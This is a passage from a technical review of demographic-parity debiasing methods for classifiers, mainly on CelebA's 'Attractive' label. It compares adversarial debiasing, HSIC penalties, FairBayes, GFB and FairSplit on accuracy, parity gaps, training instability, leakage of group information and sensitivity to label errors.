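The number t rises from 0 until the gap is small enough. On CelebA, t = 0.1 gives thresholds of about 0.59 for women and 0.38 for men. The men's threshold moves further because men are the smaller group. Each changed decision shifts their rate by more, so a change that lowers accuracy more can still be worthwhile.

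An earlier method, FairBayes, estimates η with an ordinary network and then applies these thresholds. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, GFB, also reshapes the features during training. They prove that when the permitted gap is widened, each decision that changes back raises the expected number of correct answers by | 2η − 1 |. GFB therefore tries to place faces close to the strictest threshold, where a slight widening changes many decisions back and each one recovers the most accuracy. This argument concerns how quickly accuracy recovers once some gap is allowed, and does not by itself imply higher accuracy at exact parity.

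The CelebA test predicted "Attractive" with gender as the sensitive attribute. Every method used a ResNet-18 and ten trade-off settings, with results averaged over five runs. EPO and FairBiNN train against a smoothed version of the parity gap and need a new network for each setting. YOTO's network takes the trade-off setting λ as an extra input, so one network covers all settings. The area score measures how much of the plane a method's results cover between the worst and best values of accuracy and parity gap, so higher is better. The last column is the training time for all ten settings.

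| Method | Area score | Training, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 0.773 ± 0.060 | 763 |
| FairBiNN | 0.692 ± 0.045 | 373 |
| YOTO | 0.607 ± 0.146 | 30 |
| FairBayes | 0.726 ± 0.026 | 30 |
| GFB | 0.820 ± 0.005 | 50 |

GFB had the best score and varied least between runs, and changing its setting after training took a fraction of a second. The wide range of scores on one network is evidence against the idea that the accuracy lost depends only on how much of the gap is closed. But the comparison includes no adversary and no penalty on whole score distributions, and an area score does not give the accuracy at a particular gap. GFB and FairBayes also require each person's gender at decision time.

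### If the labels are biased

If the recorded labels are biased, a classifier that departs from them may lose measured accuracy without getting any worse. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) notes that claims of an inherent trade-off assume, among other things, no sampling bias and no error in measuring what the user actually wants.

*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) tests the argument on synthetic data that include both the true outcome and the biased label. A fair model was less useful than an unfair one when judged by the biased labels, but when judged by the true outcomes it was about equally useful and discriminated much less. Han and colleagues acknowledge the problem in *FFB* and report AP and AUC alongside accuracy, but those measures use the same labels and so have the same bias.

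The bound makes it possible to test the argument for "Attractive". Suppose the corrected labels had equal base rates for women and men. The bound applies to any two sets of yes-or-no answers, so the corrected labels would have to differ from the recorded ones on at least 17% of faces. At that minimum, the annotators would have wrongly denied the label to 40% of all men and made no mistakes about women. A classifier that matched the corrected labels would then score 83% against the recorded ones. Bias of this size could justify a fall in accuracy to 83%, but not ADV's fall to 65%. For all of ADV's errors to be mistakes in the recorded labels, the corrected labels would have to differ from them on 35% of faces.

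ADV could still be more accurate than the plain network on the corrected labels, but the published figures are not enough to tell. If the corrected labels differed from the recorded ones by the minimum 17%, ADV's accuracy on them could be anywhere from 49% to 82%. The plain network's could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. It could not be higher because the network's 42-point gap would guarantee errors.

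Attractiveness also probably has no correct labels. The existing labels record the annotators' taste, and replacements would only record someone else's, whereas a career record can mismeasure a person's actual ability.

Park and He found a double standard in the labels that demographic parity does not address. They sorted CelebA's 39 other attributes into seven bundles, each made up of attributes that tend to occur together, and compared how each bundle relates to the "Attractive" label for women and for men. Having the bundle of ageing and masculine traits rather than the bundle of youthful and feminine ones lowered women's odds of being labelled attractive substantially more than men's. In a model trained on the labels, attributes related to body size counted against women but made little difference for men. A classifier could satisfy demographic parity by labelling more men attractive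 and still penalise women for looking older.

The base-rate gap may also partly reflect who is in the photographs. Park and He cite research finding that major female characters in films are mostly in their twenties and thirties, and major male characters mostly in their thirties and forties. If CelebA's celebrities follow the same pattern, annotators who judged women and men by the same standard would still have given women the label more often. Enforcing parity would then reduce accuracy even if the labels were unbiased.

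## How far the comparison depends on training, network and dataset

On the Adult income data, with gender as the sensitive attribute, adversarial debiasing closed almost all of the parity gap in one study and none of it in another. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) introduced a debiasing method of the same name and compared it with seven earlier ones, including adversarial debiasing. The table shows its result for adversarial debiasing alongside those of three other studies, in percentage points.

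| Study | Adversary's weight, λ | Parity gap, plain | Parity gap, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, *Retiring ΔDP* | 10 to 180 in its trade-off curves | 21.84 | 0.31 ± 0.69 |
| Zhao and Gordon | 5 | 18.9 | 3.2 |
| Shkabrii and colleagues | 2 | 19.4 | 6.1 ± 5.7 |
| *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* | up to 3.5 | 16.52 | 16.3 ± 7.5 |

Differences in λ probably explain much of this range, although the same λ can have different effects in different programs. They cannot explain why runs with identical settings give different results. In all seven tabular settings of *Retiring ΔDP*, accuracy varied more between runs with ADV than with REG. On ACS-Employment, the standard deviation of accuracy was 3.59 points for ADV and 0.06 for REG. ADV's AP on that dataset varied by only 0.36, so the ranking of people was stable and the scores must have shifted relative to the 0.5 threshold.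 Choosing the threshold on held-out data might have removed much of that instability.

The widest spread is in ADV's ABPC on Adult with gender, which was 87.92 ± 43.22, compared with 80.62 ± 4.62 for REG. Over ten runs, the standard error of ADV's average is about 14 points, so the 7-point difference is no evidence that REG was fairer. The mean-score gap in the same ADV runs was only 0.56 ± 0.72. ADV had probably given nearly everyone almost the same score. When each group's scores are tightly clustered, a tiny shift between the clusters can move ABPC from near 0 to near its maximum of 200, so the spread is partly due to how ABPC measures fairness.

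### Why the two networks may not settle

A toy version of the training game, with one number for each network, shows how instability can arise. Let c be the women's mean score minus the men's, and let a be the strength with which the adversary associates high scores with women. The adversary does well when the product ac is large, and the classifier does well when it is small. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

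c ← c − ηa, a ← a + ηc

With η = 0.5 and a starting gap of 1, the numbers develop as follows.

| Step | c, women's advantage | a, adversary's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 |

The classifier passes through parity between steps 3 and 4, but by then the adversary's rule is strong and keeps pushing women's scores down. By step 5, men have a larger advantage than women had at the start. The quantity c² + a² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step, so c and a spiral outwards. If the networks update alternately rather than simultaneously, and the steps are small, they circle parity without settling there. A penalty on the size of c doesn't rely on a second network that can lag behind, so it always pushes c towards zero and can overshoot by at most one step. Real networks also have a task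 loss, which may damp the circling, but the fairness of the finished classifier can still depend on when training stops.

Attempts to stabilize adversarial training have partly worked. Han and colleagues tried gradient reversal in *FFB*, but their results for the adversary on predictions were still scattered. They got stable fairness figures by shrinking the learning rate and stopping once it fell below 0.00001. Shkabrii and colleagues trained every debiasing method on the task alone for the first 50 of 150 steps, because fairness terms worked better on a network that had already learned the task. The adversary's parity gap still had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on CelebA, compared with 1.4 for an HSIC penalty. MMD-B-Fair, which uses the maximum mean discrepancy instead of an adversary, was even less stable, with a standard deviation of 13.3 points in the same test.

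Moving the adversary to the internal features seems to help more. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models on Adult and on coloured images of handwritten digits for *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*. Results from Madras and colleagues' method, which works on internal features, varied less between random seeds than results from the other methods. Reddy and colleagues also combined it with a method that splits features into sensitive and other parts. On Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, this combination improved the demographic-parity measure by an average of 9.6% but lowered accuracy by 12.7%. Combining the splitting method instead with one that aligns the groups separately within each label value improved parity by 5.8% and accuracy by 1.2%.

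### An adversary too weak to find what remains

A high adversary loss can mean that the scores contain no information about the group, or that the adversary has failed to find it. If the adversary is a single sigmoid unit, its estimate of the probability that a face belongs to group A can only rise or only fall as the score rises. In the earlier example, where group A's scores are all 0.5 and group B's are split evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, its best estimate is 50% for every face if the groups are equally large. Its loss is then ln 2, the same as if score and group were independent, and the classifier receives no gradient that would remove the difference. A penalty on mean scores misses this difference too. An adversary with a hidden layer could learn to treat middle scores differently from extreme ones.

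Developers can check whether a finished classifier still encodes the group by freezing it and training a new, stronger network to predict the group from its internal features. Reddy and colleagues did this for each model. The debiased models' features still contained information about the sensitive attribute, in many cases more than those of the plain networks. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the methods produced fairer decisions mainly because their losses balance the groups.

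Shkabrii and colleagues ran similar tests on the features that each classifier uses. Their own method, FairSplit, divides these features into two sets. An HSIC penalty makes the first set less dependent on the group, and the classifier uses only that set. The second set collects information about the group. The table gives the percentage accuracy of new classifiers in predicting gender on Adult and one of three racial groups on UTKFace. This accuracy is weighted equally across groups, so guessing gives 50 on Adult and 33 on UTKFace.

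| Method | Adult, linear | Adult, small network | UTKFace, linear | UTKFace, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 71.7 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 |
| Adversary | 80.0 | 80.1 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 72.0 | 78.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 |
| FairSplit | 60.5 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 60.6 |

On Adult, the adversary reduced the parity gap from 19.4 to 6.1 points but left gender easier for a linear classifier to predict from the features. Both results are possible because the comparison builds on the code of *FFB*, where this adversary receives only the predictions. Penalties leave much the same information in the features, so this leakage is not a particular weakness of adversaries. Even with FairSplit, a small network could predict gender on Adult from the features almost as well as it could from the plain network's features.

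Leakage matters most when developers reuse the features for another task, but it does not always undo the benefit. Shkabrii and colleagues trained FairSplit to predict high cheekbones on CelebA, using features from CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions. They then trained a new linear layer on the same features to predict "Young", without gender labels. The parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 21.4 for features from ordinary training.

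### Equal numbers and equal pressure

In its experiments on tabular data, *Retiring ΔDP* trained REG and the plain network for 10 epochs (passes through the data) and ADV for 40. Part of ADV's loss of accuracy could therefore come from longer training. Training the plain network for 40 epochs as well would have shown how much.

ADV's trade-off curves also used far larger values of λ than REG's, 10 to 180 against 0 to 1, but this difference is less unfair than it looks. Suppose two groups of equal size have positive-decision rates of ½ + d/2 and ½ − d/2, so that the parity gap is d. A penalty on the gap equals d, and it pushes with the same strength however small d becomes. A perfect adversary that sees the decisions in effect penalises their mutual information with the group, which for a small gap is

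I ≈ d²/2

The slope of d²/2 is d, so the adversary's push weakens as the gap closes. To push as hard as a penalty with weight 1, the adversary needs a weight of

λ = 1/d

This is 10 when the gap is 10 points and 100 when the gap is 1 point, so a range of 10 to 180 is reasonable for an adversary meant to reach parity.

Using the same values of λ for an adversary and a penalty, as *FFB* did, doesn't make the comparison fair. By the same approximation, when the gap is down to 10 points, an adversary with a weight of 4, the highest in *FFB*, is only as strong as a penalty with a weight of 0.4. The adversary's failure to approach parity at weights up to 4 is therefore weak evidence of what heavier weights could do.

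For each method, Shkabrii and colleagues searched over settings and chose the one with the smallest parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the plain network's AP on validation data. The table shows percentages averaged over five runs for "Attractive" on CelebA, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

| Method | AP | ΔDP_b | ABCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.5 ± 0.4 | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 35.9 |
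| Adversary | 84.9 ± 0.7 | 45.9 ± 3.4 | 31.2 |
| Fair mixup | 83.1 ± 0.1 | 37.2 ± 1.1 | 19.5 |
| MMD-B-Fair | 80.4 ± 4.6 | 37.1 ± 13.3 | 24.2 |
| Prejudice Remover | 80.6 ± 0.2 | 25.1 ± 1.2 | 13.4 |
| HSIC penalty on predictions | 81.3 ± 0.5 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 13.6 |
| Largest-gap penalty | 80.6 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 2.4 | 14.4 |
| FairSplit | 80.4 ± 1.1 | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 9.4 |

The chosen adversary had a weight of 0.2 and lost no AP, although the selection rule allowed a loss of about 4 points. Heavier adversaries in the search must either have lost more than that or failed to narrow the gap further. This is better evidence of a weakness in the adversarial method than a comparison at one arbitrary λ, because the search did find penalty weights that narrowed the gap within the allowed loss. But the fairness terms were active for only 100 steps of 128 photographs each. This may have put the adversary at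 a particular disadvantage, because it has to learn to recognise the groups before it can correct the classifier.

### Why curves are fairer than points

Fair mixup has an AP 1.8 points higher than the HSIC penalty in this table, but its parity gap is 13 points wider. A different floor on AP could have changed both results. Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids this problem. A method with the higher AP at every gap is the better choice whatever the developer's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how small the gap has to be.

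The curves also need repeated runs, because picking the best of many noisy results favours unstable methods. Suppose 14 settings of λ all have the same true parity gap, and single runs vary by 3.4 points, as the adversary's did on CelebA. The lowest result will on average be about 6 points below the true gap. Averaging five runs per setting reduces this error to less than 3 points, and measuring the chosen setting again on new data removes it. Reddy and colleagues report each model's best test result on each measure separately, so its accuracy and fairness can come from different settings. They note that this favours the models. It suits their aim of showing bias even under the best conditions, but it can't show the accuracy and fairness that a single classifier achieves together.

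### Labels other than "Attractive"

The plain network's gap depends heavily on the label. The table gives Han and colleagues' figures from *FFB*, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the lower group's share of positive decisions divided by the higher group's.

| Label | Sensitive attribute | ΔDP_b | Equal-opportunity gap | Lower share ÷ higher share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "Attractive" | Gender | 52.39 | 35.53 | 0.30 |
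| CelebA, "Wavy Hair" | Gender | 33.92 | 39.62 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, "Smiling" | Gender | 14.09 | 6.51 | 0.73 |
| CelebA, "Attractive" | Age | 41.90 | 18.83 | 0.33 |
| CelebA, "Wavy Hair" | Age | 10.27 | 6.48 | 0.65 |
| CelebA, "Smiling" | Age | 5.91 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| UTKFace, age | Gender | 25.68 | 17.16 | 0.55 |
| UTKFace, age | Race | 23.25 | 16.68 | 0.60 |

"Attractive" has by far the largest parity gaps. The relative difference is larger for "Wavy Hair", which the network assigns to women about six times as often as to men, and "Wavy Hair" also has a larger equal-opportunity gap for gender. On UTKFace, the gaps for gender and race are similar, and both fall between the gender gaps for "Smiling" and "Wavy Hair". Because age is the label in this version of UTKFace, it can't be used to test whether a method removes age bias.

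"Attractive" is also unusual because the network widens the gender gap in the labels. Its gap is 12 points wider than the 40-point gap in base rates, while the excess is about 3 points for "Wavy Hair" and 1 point for "Smiling". A method can remove that excess without moving predictions away from the label rates. Shkabrii and colleagues make this point about their adversary, which narrowed the gap from 52.8 to 45.9 points with no loss of AP. Any classifier must make some errors to close the remaining 40 points. Partial debiasing may therefore seem to reduce accuracy unusually little on "Attractive", and full parity unusually much.

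A controlled test by Shkabrii and colleagues supports the second part. They resampled CelebA to vary the gap in base rates for "Smiling" while keeping the overall shares of smiling faces and of women the same. They applied FairSplit to CLIP features with the same settings each time.

| Gap in base rates | ΔDP_b, plain | ΔDP_b, FairSplit | Loss of AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
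| 25 | 24.7 | 12.6 | 2.3 |
| 35 | 35.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| 45 | 45.7 | 20.3 | 6.7 |

The loss of AP grew more than sevenfold. FairSplit also removed far more of the gap in the last row than in the first, and the AP lost per point of gap removed stayed between about 0.14 and 0.27. The loss on "Attractive" is therefore a poor guide to the loss on a label with a smaller gap.

An adversary's success at closing the gap varies by label as well. *SHaSaM* gives results for an adversary with gradient reversal on a ResNet-18.

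| Label | Sensitive attribute | Equalised-odds gap: plain | Equalised-odds gap: adversary | Accuracy: plain | Accuracy: adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" | Gender | 27.8 | 24.9 | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| "Attractive" | Age | 16.8 | 14.7 | 79.8 | 74.6 |
| "Big Nose" | Gender | 17.6 | 14.0 | 84.0 | 82.5 |
| "Big Nose" | Age | 14.7 | 10.0 | 84.5 | 83.3 |
| "Bags Under Eyes" | Gender | 15.0 | 6.7 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
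| "Bags Under Eyes" | Age | 12.7 | 5.9 | 83.8 | 82.3 |

The adversary removed more than half the equalised-odds gap on "Bags Under Eyes" but only about a tenth on "Attractive", where it also lost the most accuracy. A study that used only "Attractive" would have underestimated how well the adversary can work. These figures don't show how it would rank on demographic parity.

The comparison also depends on the mix of faces in the training data. Shkabrii and colleagues resampled CelebA's training faces so that one gender made up only 5% of them, and kept every method's settings the same. The adversary's parity gap was 52.3 points, close to the plain network's 54.0, while the HSIC penalty's was 19.4. Reddy and colleagues found that more data can help an adversary when one group is very rare. They kept the smaller group at 0.1% of their digit images and increased the total up to a thousandfold.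 Madras and colleagues' adversarial method improved as the number of examples grew, but the plain convolutional network improved little.

### Other networks

Plain convolutional networks had gender gaps of 50.6 to 53.2 points on "Attractive" in *FFB*, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* and Shkabrii and colleagues' tests. The fully connected network in *Retiring ΔDP* had a gap about 10 points smaller. The type of network may explain the difference, but one fully connected result is weak evidence.

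*FFB* compared nine convolutional networks with 11.6 million to 126.9 million adjustable weights and found no clear relationship between size and fairness. Shkabrii and colleagues found larger differences between networks when they applied FairSplit to five of them without changing its settings. The results are for "Attractive" and gender.

| Network | AP: plain | AP: FairSplit | ΔDP_b: plain | ΔDP_b: FairSplit |
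|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 52.8 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 53.2 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 52.4 | 25.5 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 84.9 | 82.6 | 50.6 | 31.2 |
| MobileNetV4-S | 84.0 | 74.7 | 51.6 | 19.3 |

Without debiasing, the two networks perform almost the same, but FairSplit reduced AP more than twice as much on MobileNetV4-S as on ResNet-18 and left about the same parity gap on both. Tuning FairSplit for each network might reduce the difference in AP loss. A λ that works on one network cannot be assumed to work on another.

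Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. Shkabrii and colleagues trained one on FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, to predict whether a person is at least 30. FairSplit cut the gender gap from 23.0 to 9.5 points and kept 97% of the plain network's AP. In *SHaSaM*, replacing the ResNet-18 with a transformer raised the method's accuracy on "Attractive" from 81.3% to 84.0%, while its equalised-odds gap for gender fell only from 5.5 to 5.3.

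HSIC-type penalties therefore have some support on transformers and on features from large pre-trained networks. It is less clear whether the comparison with adversaries also holds for these networks. *SHaSaM* does not test an adversary on a transformer, and Shkabrii and colleagues compare FairSplit only with ordinary training on these networks. Kamalaruban and colleagues report poor results for an adversary on a large pre-trained network, but these are inconclusive because their set-up kept the task labels and gender labels separate.

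### Errors in the labels

Annotators can disagree about whether a face is attractive or young, and a wrong label affects training and measurement differently. Shkabrii and colleagues tested the effect on training by corrupting CelebA's gender labels without changing FairSplit's settings.

| Gender labels in training | AP | ΔDP_b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct as recorded | 80.4 | 18.3 |
| 10% missing | 81.0 | 21.8 |
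| 30% missing | 81.4 | 28.0 |
| 10% wrong | 82.8 | 28.3 |
| 30% wrong | 85.5 | 53.1 |
| No debiasing | 84.5 | 52.8 |

Having 10% of the group labels wrong did as much harm as having 30% missing. If each label is wrong with probability e and the groups are equally large, the mean-score gap between the recorded groups is only 1 − 2e times the true gap. Measures that grow with the square of the gap, such as HSIC and mutual information, shrink roughly by the square of that factor. With 30% of labels wrong, the gap shrinks to 0.4 times its true size and the penalty to about 0.16 times. A larger penalty weight might partly compensate.

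Errors in the target label distort the measurements. Suppose 10% of the "Attractive" labels in the test set are wrong at random. A classifier with a true accuracy of a then has a measured accuracy of

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

Every measured difference in accuracy is a fifth smaller than the true one, so a measured loss of 14 points from debiasing would be a true loss of 17.5. The measured ΔDP_b does not change, because it doesn't use the target label.

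Label errors can greatly change the measured equal-opportunity gap. For example, a classifier might have a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% for both women and men, with true base rates of 68% for women and 28% for men. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 5% of the women labelled attractive are really negatives, compared with 22% of the men. The measured true-positive rates are then 77% for women and 67% for men, a gap of 10 points when the true gap is zero. Real label errors probably cluster on borderline faces, which could make the false gap larger or smaller.

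Errors in the sensitive-attribute labels make ΔDP_b look too small. For gender on CelebA, the effect is probably minor, since Liu and colleagues' network agreed with 98% of the "Male" labels and could not have done so if many were wrong at random. It agreed with only 87% of the "Young" labels, so 10% of those could be wrong at random. Because older faces are the smaller group, more than a quarter of the faces labelled "older" would then actually be young, and a measured age gap of 42 points would correspond to a true gap of about 61.
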